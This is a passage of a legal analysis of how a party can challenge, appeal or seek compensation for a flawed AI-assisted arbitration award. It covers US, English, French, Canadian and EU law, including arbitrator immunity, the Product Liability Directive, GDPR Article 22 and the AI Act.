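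Marta would have her best case if the award relied on facts neither party raised. For example, if the draft says her ceilings failed a fire inspection that appears nowhere in the file, she could invoke her rights to be heard and to see the evidence (Articles 18 and 24 of the UNCITRAL text), because she had no way to answer evidence that she never saw and that may never have existed. An arbitrator with construction experience can use general knowledge of how builders hang ceilings, but the parties should have had the chance to dispute a specific fact such as an inspection of this building.

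She has a good chance of success in England and Model Law countries if the award depended on the inspection, and a fair chance in the United States, where she would rely on the misbehaviour ground. If the award also rejected her claim as late, and that reason was sound, the inspection may not have affected the outcome. Even if she wins in England, the court must send the award back to the same arbitrator unless that would be inappropriate. He could then hear both sides on the inspection and reject her claim again.

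In the last version, the award contains no visible mistake, but Marta discovers that the contractor's parent company owns a large stake in the firm that built the AI tool. American law allows a court to overturn an award for evident partiality "in the arbitrators", and the tool's maker is not an arbitrator. If Evans is right about the Act's wording, the Act may not cover a biased tool. Marta would have to connect the conflict to the arbitrator, for example by proving that he knew about it and kept quiet. American courts have cancelled awards because an arbitrator hid business dealings with a party, but in Marta's case the dealings were not the arbitrator's own.

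English arbitrators now have a statutory duty of disclosure, like the one in the Model Law, that covers circumstances they ought reasonably to know about. Marta could argue that an arbitrator who lets a system propose the outcome ought to find out who owns it. But the duty concerns the arbitrator's own impartiality, and a court could easily decide that an investment in a software company has no bearing on that. Her case is weak everywhere unless she can show that the contractor influenced what the tool wrote, which could amount to fraud. She must also act quickly. Under the English Act, a party who knew of an irregularity and continued without objecting usually cannot raise it later, and the Model Law gives a party only fifteen days to challenge an arbitrator after learning of a reason to doubt him.

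Marta would have had a better argument in every version if the parties had agreed on how the arbitrator could use AI. According to the Kluwer post, if their rules or a procedural order ban AI drafting, or require the arbitrator to disclose it, a breach is a procedural defect under Article V. Without such an agreement, that ground does not oblige the arbitrator to disclose anything. The Model Law and section 68 have equivalent grounds, and in the United States Marta could argue that the arbitrator exceeded his powers. In each case, she would still have to prove that he used AI.

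### Why parties cannot contract for fuller review under the American Act

A term that limits the arbitrator's use of AI gives the parties a new way to meet an existing ground for overturning an award, but under *Hall Street* they cannot add a ground, such as legal error. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the clause in that case required the judge to cancel or correct any award that contained legal errors or whose factual findings lacked substantial evidence. That review would have been more or less an ordinary appeal.

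Justice Souter's main argument relied on the kind of conduct the Act lists. Under an old rule of interpretation, when a list of specific items ends with a general term, courts read that term as covering only similar things. The Act's grounds concern extreme conduct, such as corruption and misconduct, and the list does not end with a general term. He reasoned that if the Act would need a general term to cover even similar conduct, parties could not add a ground as different as a mistake of law.

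He also compared Section 5 of the Act with Section 9. Section 5 tells courts to follow the parties' method of appointing an arbitrator and provides another only if they have none, so Congress knew how to write a rule that a contract can override. Section 9 says that a court "must grant" confirmation and has no such wording.

*Hall Street* left another possible ground in doubt. In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Supreme Court mentioned "manifest disregard" of the law, and some lower courts treated this as a separate reason to vacate an award. Souter thought the phrase might have only referred collectively to the grounds in section 10, and courts have disagreed since then about whether it survives. Manifest disregard would not help Marta much with the misread clause, because it usually requires an arbitrator who knew the rule and chose to ignore it, not one who failed to spot a machine's error.

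In *Hall Street*, the landlord's side predicted that parties would abandon arbitration if they could not have fuller review, while one of the tenant's supporters predicted that they would abandon the courts if fuller review were allowed. Souter wrote that the Court did not know who was right, and that the statute's text settled the case anyway.

### Where a fuller appeal is still possible

One route is state law, which *Hall Street* left open, and Texas is the clearest example. In *Nafta Traders v. Quinn*, cited in the law firm Dykema's *The New AAA/ICDR Appellate Rules Need Careful Consideration*, the Texas Supreme Court let parties widen the review of an award. The parties had agreed that the arbitrator had no authority to make a serious legal error, so an award containing one exceeded his powers, which is a normal ground for cancellation in Texas. Dykema warned that nobody had yet established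 the limits of this freedom. New Jersey has a separate statute that lets parties have a court review an award for errors of law. In both states, the clause must clearly choose the state's law, and a party who ends up arguing under the federal Act may lose the wider review.

England allows the kind of agreement that *Hall Street* rejected, but only for questions of law. If all the parties agree to an appeal under section 69, the loser does not need the court's permission. Without that agreement, the judge gives permission only if the question substantially affects a party's rights and the tribunal was asked to decide it. On the facts in the award, the tribunal's answer must be obviously wrong, or the question must be of general public importance and the answer open to serious doubt. The judge must also think it just for a court to decide the question even though the parties chose arbitration.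 A dispute over one subcontractor's payment clause is unlikely to be of public importance, so Marta would have to show an obvious error.

The parties can also exclude section 69 in their contract, and an agreement to do without reasons has the same effect. If an award has reasons but they are too thin for the court to assess a challenge, the court can order the tribunal to expand them. This power could be useful against an arbitrator who signed an AI draft without understanding it, because he would have to explain a decision he may not have made, although he could ask the AI to write the explanation too.

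The third option avoids courts. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013), the parties can agree, in their original contract or later, that the loser may appeal the award to a second private panel. The loser has thirty days to file. The panel has three members unless the parties agree on one, and it normally decides on written arguments, without new evidence, in about three months. It can overturn an award for a "material and prejudicial" legal error or a "clearly erroneous" finding of fact. It cannot order a new hearing or send the case back to the arbitrator, so it must adopt the award or write its own.

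JAMS, another large American arbitration provider, uses a different standard. Under its *Arbitration Appeal Procedures* (2025), the panel reviews an award as the first appeal court in that jurisdiction would review a trial judge's decision. In most American courts, that means deciding legal questions afresh and deferring to the trial judge on the facts. The losing party has only fourteen days to file. A JAMS panel cannot send the case back either, but it can reopen the record for evidence that its own reading of the law has made necessary. A party who agreed to the procedure cannot stop it by refusing to take part. Anderson Kill's *Appellate Procedures in Arbitration* (2023) compares both sets of rules with those of a third institution, CPR. A few blockchain systems also have their own appeal rounds.

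The main advantage of a private appeal for Marta is that she would not have to prove anything about AI. The panel compares the award with the contract, the law and the record, regardless of whether the arbitrator or his software made the mistake. It could correct the misread clause, and a JAMS panel could then take evidence on what the extra work was worth. The panel could also disregard the invented case and treat the fire inspection finding as clearly erroneous because nothing in the record supports it. The tool maker's ties are not a ground for appeal under the American Arbitration Association's rules, but if she also had an error to appeal, she could get a decision from people who had not used the tool.

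After a private appeal, the loser can still go to court on the usual statutory grounds. The English Act requires losers to use any private appeal first, and its 28-day deadline for going to court starts when they learn the result. The American Act has no equivalent, so the association's rules cover this by contract. Once the loser appeals, the parties agree to treat the original award as not yet final and the deadline for going to court as suspended.

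Price is a bigger obstacle. The American Arbitration Association charges a $6,000 filing fee, and the person who appeals must also pay the panel unless the other side appeals too. If three panel members each bill 20 hours at $500 an hour, their fees come to $30,000 and Marta's total is $36,000. She would need at least a 40 percent chance of winning the full $90,000 to break even, before paying her own lawyer. If she loses, the panel can make her pay the contractor's appeal costs as well. The association says it developed the rules for large, complex cases, and at these prices they suit small ones badly.

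Consumers have even less access to appeals. The 2013 rules exclude standard-form consumer contracts whose terms the customer cannot negotiate. According to the law firm Sidley's *AAA Revises Consumer and Employment Workplace Arbitration Rules* (2025), the association's revised consumer rules now include an appeal process, but only where the arbitration agreement provides for one. The business normally writes that agreement, so it decides whether its customers can appeal.

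### Belgium's experiment with less review

A Belgian law of 27 March 1985 abolished setting aside for awards made in Belgium if none of the parties was a Belgian national or resident or a company based there. *International Commercial Arbitration in Belgium*, an article in a US arbitration journal, links the law to complaints that national laws gave losers too many ways to attack an award, and to a new trend of leaving review to the country where the winner tried to enforce it. Belgium also hoped to attract foreign businesses that wanted a final result.

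In *Survey of a New Statute Amending Belgian Legislation on Arbitration* (1997), Bernard Hanotiau, a member of the Brussels and Paris bars, wrote that the reform had dissuaded parties from choosing Belgium rather than encouraged them, with notable exceptions such as the Eurotunnel arbitration. A law of 19 May 1998, in force from 17 August, replaced the automatic ban with an opt-out. Foreign parties could again ask a Belgian court to set an award aside, unless they had agreed in advance to give up that right.

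Marta's case suggests one reason why the ban was unattractive. Court review at the place of enforcement protects a party ordered to pay, because the winner has to come there to collect. It doesn't help a claimant who wrongly receives nothing. Under the 1985 law, a foreign claimant whose arbitrator had invented the decisive fact could not have asked any Belgian court to cancel the award. A business can't know when it signs a contract whether it will be the claimant or the defendant.

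Parties choose a seat for many reasons, so the link between the 1985 law and Belgium's poor results is plausible but not proven. The episode also only partly answers the question the Supreme Court left open in *Hall Street*. It suggests that businesses want a court to be able to cancel an unfair award, but the law never offered or removed an appeal on the merits, so the episode provides little evidence about whether they would pay for one.

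Parties without Belgian ties can still give up the right to annulment, but Loyens & Loeff's *Challenging and Enforcing Arbitration Awards* (2024) explains that they must do so by an explicit declaration, in the arbitration agreement or later. In December 2018, a tribunal seated in Brussels ordered Poland to pay damages to Manchester Securities Corporation, an American investor. The parties had made no such declaration, so Poland could ask a Brussels court to set the award aside, and the court did. According to Global Arbitration News, this was the first time a Belgian court had set aside an award under an investment treaty. Under the 1985 law, Poland could not have brought the case.

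## Who can be made to pay for a wrong award

Even if Marta gets a court to cancel the award, nobody automatically repays her costs. Suppose she spent $20,000 on the arbitration and $15,000 on the court challenge. She can bring her $90,000 claim again, so she has lost up to $35,000 and some months. If she misses the deadline for a challenge, the award stands and she has lost the claim itself, assuming it was a good one. Courts rarely make anyone pay for a bad arbitration, and when they do, the payment usually covers wasted costs rather than the value of the lost claim.

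Marta could try to sue the arbitrator, the institution that ran the case, the company that built the AI, or the contractor if it proposed using AI. Lawyers raised the issue of liability as soon as the American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator. In Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025), *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, Daniel Guadalupe asked whether the AI, its human supervisors or both would be responsible for a defective award. The association makes the human responsible, which contributors Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers thought gave the parties a person to hold to account. In most countries, however, the parties cannot make that person pay.

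### The arbitrator

The parties appoint and pay the arbitrator, so Marta could sue him for breach of contract or negligence. In the United States he would rely on arbitral immunity. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the Supreme Court gave people who decide cases inside government agencies the same protection as judges, and almost every federal appeals court has since recognised it for private arbitrators, according to *Survey Responses on Arbitrator Immunity* (2026) from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA). The survey contains individual local lawyers' accounts of the law in 15 jurisdictions, which ICCA did not analyse or compare, as its *Research Group on Arbitrator Immunity* explains.

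Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia have adopted a uniform statute that gives arbitrators the same immunity as judges, even if they failed to disclose a conflict of interest. In the United States, arbitrators' immunity covers negligence and, in most courts, misconduct or fraud in deciding the case. Statutes in Delaware and Georgia withhold it from certain arbitrators who act in bad faith, and Arkansas makes an exception for misconduct.

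Arbitrators have immunity because their role resembles a judge's, so some courts have held that they lose it if they never decide the case. Marta would probably lose if she argued that an arbitrator who signed a machine's draft without reading it did not decide the case. The existing cases involve arbitrators who delayed, withdrew or produced no award. Her arbitrator issued one, and issuing an award is the act that immunity most clearly protects.

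Suing could also cost her lawyer money. In *Landmark Ventures v. Cohen* (2014), a New York federal court ordered a claimant's lawyer and law firm to pay $20,000 for a suit that immunity plainly barred. In another case, a court made a lawyer pay just over $400,000. ICCA's American contributors found only one federal court that had made an arbitrator forfeit his fee. He had failed to decide the case for almost six years.

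Section 29 of the English Arbitration Act 1996 exempts arbitrators from liability for anything they do in that role unless someone shows bad faith, and it also covers their employees and agents. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, arbitrators could still face costs if they resigned or a court removed them. The 2025 reform narrowed both exceptions. Under its provisions on *The arbitral tribunal*, a court can order an arbitrator to pay the costs of removal proceedings only for bad faith. The amended text in lexmea's *English Arbitration Act 1996* makes a resigning arbitrator liable only if the resignation was unreasonable.

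Carelessness, however serious, is not bad faith. An arbitrator who never opened the file but wrote that he had considered all the evidence would be at more risk of liability, because he would have knowingly told the parties something false. *Arbitration. Legal Risks for Product Liability*, an article on claims against arbitration providers, found no reported English case in which an arbitrator or institution had been liable to a user, apart from cases of fraud and other intentional wrongs.

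Ontario courts also reject negligence claims against arbitrators. One did so in 1999 even though the arbitrator's errors had left the award with little or no value, according to ICCA's Canadian contributors. Quebec protects arbitrators slightly less. The Government of Quebec's guide *Arbitration* explains that parties can sue an arbitrator only for bad faith or an "intentional or gross fault". Under the province's Civil Code, gross fault includes gross carelessness.

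This exception could matter in the dispute that led to *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in which the Superior Court of Quebec cancelled an award because it cited invented authorities. A care home operator was seeking an estimated C$1,225,000. The case named the arbitrator, who said he had trusted his AI service, but the claimants asked only for cancellation. To win damages, they would have to show that relying on the service without checking its citations was gross carelessness. They would also have to show what they lost, which is hard because they can now pursue the claim again.

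### Less protection in France

French courts do not make arbitrators pay for ordinary mistakes in deciding a case, but they allow claims for fraud, wilful misconduct, gross negligence and refusal to decide. Immunity also does not cover breaches of the arbitrator's contract with the parties, such as hiding a conflict of interest or letting the deadline pass without asking for an extension. ICCA's French contributors report several successful claims.

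In a case decided by the Paris Court of Appeal in 2019, a claimant went through two arbitrations. The court ordered the first arbitrator, who had not been impartial, to pay the lawyers' fees for the second arbitration. It held the second arbitrator and the arbitral institution jointly responsible for the loss they had caused, because the arbitrator had failed to request more time and the institution had mismanaged the financial side of the case.

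French courts strictly limit this compensation. In February 2024 the Cour de cassation held that when a court had cancelled an award and replaced it with a smaller one, the party who had won the larger award could not recover the difference from the arbitrator. French courts have also refused to compensate a party for the lost chance of winning when it could have taken its case to court after the cancellation. Some scholars would allow that claim if the time limit for suing had expired, but no reported decision has done so.

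In France, Marta might recover her wasted $35,000, but probably not her $90,000. She would have to show that the arbitrator's use of AI was gross negligence or a breach of his contract. She could reasonably argue that an arbitrator hired to judge a case breaks his contract by letting software decide it, just as he does by letting the deadline pass. But French immunity covers an arbitrator who read the file and missed a false citation.

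### The institution

An institution such as the American Arbitration Association takes the parties' fees, provides the rules and may supply the AI. Marta could sue it for breaking its contract or providing a defective service, but American courts generally give institutions the same immunity as arbitrators for work connected with the decision. In 2022, a Quebec judge extended the arbitrator's protection to the association after a company asked a court to replace its arbitrator and order the return of fees (Arbitration Matters' *Québec*).

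In the United States, an arbitral institution's immunity does not cover everything it does. ICCA cites *Hopper v. American Arbitration Association* (2017), in which a federal appeals court treated advertising before a case began as separate from the decision. So Marta might claim that the institution exaggerated its AI's accuracy. But the American Arbitration Association's rules excluded its liability for any act or omission connected with an arbitration. In *Schorr* (2022), a New York federal court relied on such a clause to dismiss false advertising and contract claims that immunity did not cover.

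A flaw in software may affect every case it handles, which could give parties a better argument against immunity. In 2010, a Minnesota federal court refused to dismiss a claim against the National Arbitration Forum on immunity grounds because the plaintiffs alleged bias and corruption throughout the institution's work. The parties settled before the court decided whether immunity applied. Subcontractors might attempt a similar claim if they could prove that an institution's AI systematically favoured main contractors.

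English arbitral institutions may have less statutory protection than arbitrators. Section 74 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* protects an institution from liability for appointing or nominating an arbitrator, unless it acts in bad faith. It also prevents a party from suing the institution for the arbitrator's conduct merely because it made the appointment. Supplying a tool that drafts the award is a different activity, so the institution would need to rely on an exclusion clause, which English courts can disregard in many contracts if it is unreasonable. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal refused in 2009 to apply a clause in the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) because it would have let the institution avoid its essential obligation to the parties.

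### Why arbitrators have immunity and software companies may not

Immunity protects the decision from pressure, because an arbitrator who feared a lawsuit might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. It also protects finality, because the loser could otherwise reargue the whole case by suing the arbitrator. Without immunity, few people would accept a modest fee to decide a $90,000 dispute, because they would risk having to pay $90,000 themselves.

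These reasons apply only partly to a software company. An engineer who trains a model does not know who will appear in Marta's case and has little reason to fear either side. A company might still train its system to avoid results that provoke expensive lawsuits, which would favour parties who can afford to sue. Companies can insure themselves against these lawsuits and raise their prices, although a small start-up might leave the market instead.

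Finality is a better argument for protecting the company. To prove her loss, Marta would have to show that a correct award would have given her money, so the court would have to examine the dispute the parties had sent to arbitration. But the contractor would keep its victory and would not have to defend the case again.

English and Canadian courts already deny immunity to many professionals whose opinions settle what someone must pay. In *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah* (1974), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed an owner to sue an architect who had negligently certified payments to a builder. A year later, in *Arenson*, it held that accountants who valued shares were not immune merely because both sides had agreed to accept their figure. ICCA's Canadian contributors summarise the conditions for immunity in these cases as a dispute submitted for decision, an adjudicative process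 and independence. A company that sells drafting software to an arbitrator does not clearly meet any of these conditions.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similarly narrow approach in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993). It denied absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because a reporter doesn't exercise a judge's discretion. A supplier of transcription software would be in the same position. Proposing an outcome is closer to judging, but a company whose software does so is still not judging if a human makes the decision.

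The company has a stronger claim to immunity when its system decides alone, because the parties have submitted their dispute to it. But that claim depends on whether the system counts as an arbitrator. If Evans is right that it does not, the winner cannot use the Federal Arbitration Act to enforce the decision, and the company loses its best basis for immunity. Some statutes could protect suppliers anyway. Georgia's covers people whom the parties ask to provide administrative services for an arbitration, and a company named in the arbitration clause might argue that it qualifies.

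### Suing the company that built the AI

Even without immunity, the developer has several good defences. Marta would usually have no contract with the developer, because the arbitrator or institution bought the software. The buyer has a contract but did not lose the $90,000. Standard terms for AI services also commonly warn that outputs may be wrong, require the user to check them and cap damages at roughly the fees paid. Evans notes that developers disclaim responsibility for specific outcomes.

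Marta could sue in negligence instead, but courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A manufacturer may owe compensation to a worker injured by its defective machine, even if it had no dealings with the worker, but if defective software only costs Marta money, many American courts leave the matter to contract law. Some exceptions allow claims against people who negligently supply information to guide others in business. English law has a similar exception if the supplier accepted responsibility towards the person who relied on the information.

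The English exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless report about a client's finances. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability, but the bank won because it had given the report "without responsibility". A developer's warning could therefore defeat Marta's claim even though she never signed the developer's terms, particularly if she saw the warning before agreeing to use the tool. French law has no general bar on claims for financial loss, so her claim might have a better chance in France.

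*Artificial Intelligence and Arbitration* (Bakst, Harden and colleagues, 2022) lists product liability among the areas of American law that bear on AI in dispute resolution. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man brought a product liability suit over a risk-assessment tool that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under the state's law. In 2025 a Florida judge let product claims proceed against the makers of a chatbot app, but that case concerned a teenager's death, and Marta's concerns money.

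Even if a court accepted a duty, Marta would have to prove that the software caused her loss. The developer would reply that the arbitrator was supposed to check the draft and that his signature made the decision his own. To rebut this, she would need to know what the draft contained, what he changed and whether he would have reached the same result without it. Er and colleagues report that the American Arbitration Association does not let parties see the AI's draft. In the United States and Canada, arbitrators generally cannot be forced to testify about how they reached a decision, although some American courts allow questions when there is evidence of misconduct.

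The more carefully the arbitrator reviews the draft, therefore, the easier it is for the developer to blame him for any remaining error. If he barely reviews it, Marta has a better case against the developer, but much of the fault is still his, and he is immune. Evans describes an "accountability gap" in arbitration by AI alone. A similar gap exists when a human signs the award, because signing makes the arbitrator responsible, and he is the person the law protects most.

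### What European Union law adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes several of these obstacles. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. They cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order them to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or its causal role when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

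None of this helps someone whose only loss from an arbitration is money, because the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. Under the preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, so a homeowner who loses €20,000 because of a faulty AI draft cannot recover it under the directive. She might have a claim if she could prove that the award caused her a recognised psychological injury.

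The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

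The proposal would have done little for Marta anyway. It left national law to decide which losses people could recover. Its preamble also excluded cases, such as AI-assisted awards, in which AI only gave information or advice to a human who then made the decision, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to a human act. An AI-decided award would have fit the proposal better, but the loser would still have needed a national law that allowed claims for financial loss.

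### The party that proposed the AI

Marta's contractor might have proposed the AI system or written it into its standard contract. It does not normally owe its opponent a duty to choose a good decision-maker, and it would answer that Marta agreed to the choice. She could claim for misrepresentation, fraud or breach of contract if she had evidence that, for example, the contractor lied about the tool's independence or breached agreed limits on its use. If the contractor merely made a poor suggestion in good faith, she would probably recover nothing.

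A winner may still have to return money. If Ana had paid her builder €20,000 and a court then cancelled the award, the award would no longer entitle him to keep the money. Ana could recover it without proving that he had done anything wrong. Marta was the claimant and received nothing, so she has no payment to recover. Either might also have a claim against her own lawyer for recommending an AI system the lawyer did not understand, but she would have to prove that a different procedure would have produced a better result.

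### When the state had to pay

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much easier recovery can be when the organisation that automates a decision also takes the money. From 2015 the government used an automated system, based on rules rather than modern AI, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits paid. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove they had not been overpaid.

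In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. According to the court's 2021 judgment on a class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The court also approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, after a royal commission exposed how officials ran the scheme, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

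People who received Robodebt refunds did not need to prove that a programmer had been negligent, because the government had taken money they did not owe and had to return it. They could also sue together, because the same calculation had affected hundreds of thousands of people. In arbitration, the money goes to the opponent, and awards are usually confidential, so a loser may never learn that the same software made the same error in another case. Robodebt refunds still took years, and compensation took longer.

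### Ways to fill the gap

One option is to narrow arbitrators' immunity. Catovic (2024), in a master's thesis, argues that arbitrators should be liable for manifest disregard of the law, the applicable rules or the procedure. This would cover an arbitrator who knowingly ignored a rule requiring checks of AI output. It would be less useful against one who trusted a false citation, because he did not know he was departing from the law. The main objection is that every losing party could allege manifest disregard, and arbitrators would have to pay lawyers to defend against even hopeless claims.

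Institutions could instead cut the fees of arbitrators who fail to check an AI draft. According to Mondaq's *Understanding the Liability of Arbitrators*, the ICC announced in 2016 that it would cut the fees of arbitrators who submitted draft awards late. Fee cuts are simple to administer, but inadequate checking is much harder to establish than lateness, and a cut of a few thousand dollars would not cover Marta's loss.

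Insurance could provide larger sums. The Paris Bar insures its lawyers against liability for up to €4 million, which typically extends to their work as arbitrators, and some American lawyers' policies also cover that work. But liability insurance pays only what the insured person legally owes, so if the arbitrator is immune, the insurer owes Marta nothing. A different policy could pay her directly whenever a court cancelled an award because of an AI error, regardless of fault. The strongest objection is that this would compensate only the errors that courts recognise. In most countries, Marta would receive nothing for the misread clause in her contract, because courts would not cancel the award over it.

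A legislature or institution could also require the developer to post a bond, a sum set aside in advance to pay people whom its system harms. Similarly, the Model Law lets a tribunal require a party seeking a temporary order to provide security against the damage the order may cause. A bond would protect Marta if the developer went bankrupt. But someone would still have to decide whether the software or the human arbitrator had caused the error, and her negligence claim would probably fail on that question. Paying automatically after every cancellation would avoid this problem, but developers would then pay for some mistakes that were entirely the arbitrator's.

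The institution could promise to have a human arbitrator rehear the case for free. If the promise applied only after a court had cancelled the award, Marta would have to win in court first. If she could demand a rehearing simply because she had lost, she would not have to prove an error, a cause or anyone's fault. The human arbitrator could correct the misread clause as easily as the invented inspection, and she might recover the $90,000 from the contractor, who owed it.

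The strongest objection to free human rehearings is cost. Suppose a human decision costs $6,000 and an AI-assisted one costs $4,000. If losers demand a $6,000 rehearing in a third of cases, the average cost rises to $6,000 and the saving disappears. Losers have good reason to request a free rehearing, and the winner would have to pay lawyers again. A deposit that the loser forfeits if the rehearing does not improve the result would discourage weak requests, but it would also deter people who had spent their money on the first arbitration.

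## Rights to contest an automated decision

Arbitration institutions can choose whether to offer losing parties a rehearing by a human, but EU law already entitles some people to a weaker form of human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates the software. Both laws can affect arbitration, but neither adds a ground for cancelling an award.

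### When a person can refuse a machine's decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose Ana's café is in an EU country, she signed the building contract in her own name, and an AI system with no human arbitrator orders her to pay €20,000. Article 22 would seem to cover this decision because it uses information about her, such as what she agreed to and paid, and leaves her owing money. However, the EU Court of Justice has not yet applied the article to arbitration.

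The company that runs the system could still rely on an exception. One covers decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, but most countries have no law authorising machine arbitrators. Another covers decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data. Ana's contract is with the builder, so the AI company would need its own contract with her, such as terms she accepted when the case began, and would have to show that automation was necessary for it. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. A human arbitrator can decide a dispute about leaking pipes, so the company would have to argue that no human could do so at a price the parties would pay.

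The last exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. A line in the builder's standard terms would probably not be enough. People can withdraw consent at any time, whereas a party who has agreed to arbitrate normally cannot back out. Ana could withdraw hers the day before the decision and perhaps insist on a human arbitrator. Withdrawing after the decision would not help her, because withdrawal does not undo what the company lawfully did before it.

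Even if the contract or consent exception applies, the company must let Ana obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data, including anything she adds. A reviewer could therefore reread the warranty, which a court hearing a challenge to an award would not do. But the reviewer can be the company's own employee, and Article 22 does not specify how wrong a decision must be before the reviewer changes it.

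If the system's decision counts as a final award, a person who reviews it afterwards may be able to correct only clerical or similar errors. A careful operator would therefore offer the review while the decision is still a draft.

If the company ignores Ana's rights, she can complain to a data protection authority or sue. Article 82 allows compensation for financial loss as well as distress, so it avoids the main obstacle to suing a developer for negligence. She would still have to prove that the breach caused her loss, since the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone is not enough. If a human would have ordered her to pay €5,000 instead of €20,000, she has lost €15,000, but if a human would also have ordered €20,000, she has no financial loss to claim. It is unclear whether the company could invoke an arbitrator's immunity.

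### When a score or a draft counts as the decision

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice limited that option in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and the bank turned her down. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

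The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know and the agency would have had no duty to tell her. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

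Suppose an institution's AI system proposes that Ana pay €20,000 and a human arbitrator signs the draft. If arbitrators almost always adopt the system's proposals, she could argue that the proposal was the decision. She might then not have to prove what her own arbitrator did, which is the hardest part of a delegation claim. Evidence that arbitrators had changed the outcome in only two of a thousand drafts would help her, although they would also rarely change the drafts of a very accurate system. A court could also distinguish her case from SCHUFA, because the bank there had a score it could not check, while an arbitrator has the whole file and a duty to judge it.

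Other courts have examined whether a human's role was more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's defence that its staff had reviewed decisions to remove drivers from its app, because their involvement was little more than symbolic. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not have been enough. The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to answer requests for this information, extendable by two. An answer within a month would reach Ana before the Model Law's three-month deadline for challenging an award, but a later one might not.

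### Changes to Article 22 in 2025 and 2026

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally let organisations make significant decisions by software alone on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If Ana's café were in Manchester, the company would no longer need her explicit consent, but it would still have to inform her, hear her objections and provide a human review on request.

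In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's version in a package of digital reforms, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. The contract exception would have applied even if a human could have made the decision, removing Ana's best argument against it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. By August 2026 Parliament had not settled its position, and the existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree on a text, according to the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY.

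### What the AI Act covers in arbitration

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) gives arbitration as an example of such dispute resolution. Mediation usually falls outside because its result is not binding by itself, but a consumer scheme whose decisions bind only the trader is covered.

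A system can be high-risk without recommending an outcome. The Commission classes tools that draft decisions or their reasoning as high-risk, along with tools that analyse the facts of a case to select precedents and suggest how they apply. It excludes transcription, simple document searches and chronologies of the evidence. Tools that polish the style of a finished decision would also be exempt from the high-risk duties. If one product combines several functions, the Commission would assess them together. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AI in Arbitration* notes that a provider cannot avoid the classification merely by requiring human involvement.

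Point 8(a) refers to systems that assist, so a system that decides alone fits the wording less neatly. However, it would be odd to regulate a machine that drafts an award and exempt one that replaces the arbitrator. The draft does not settle the matter. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft's companion volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

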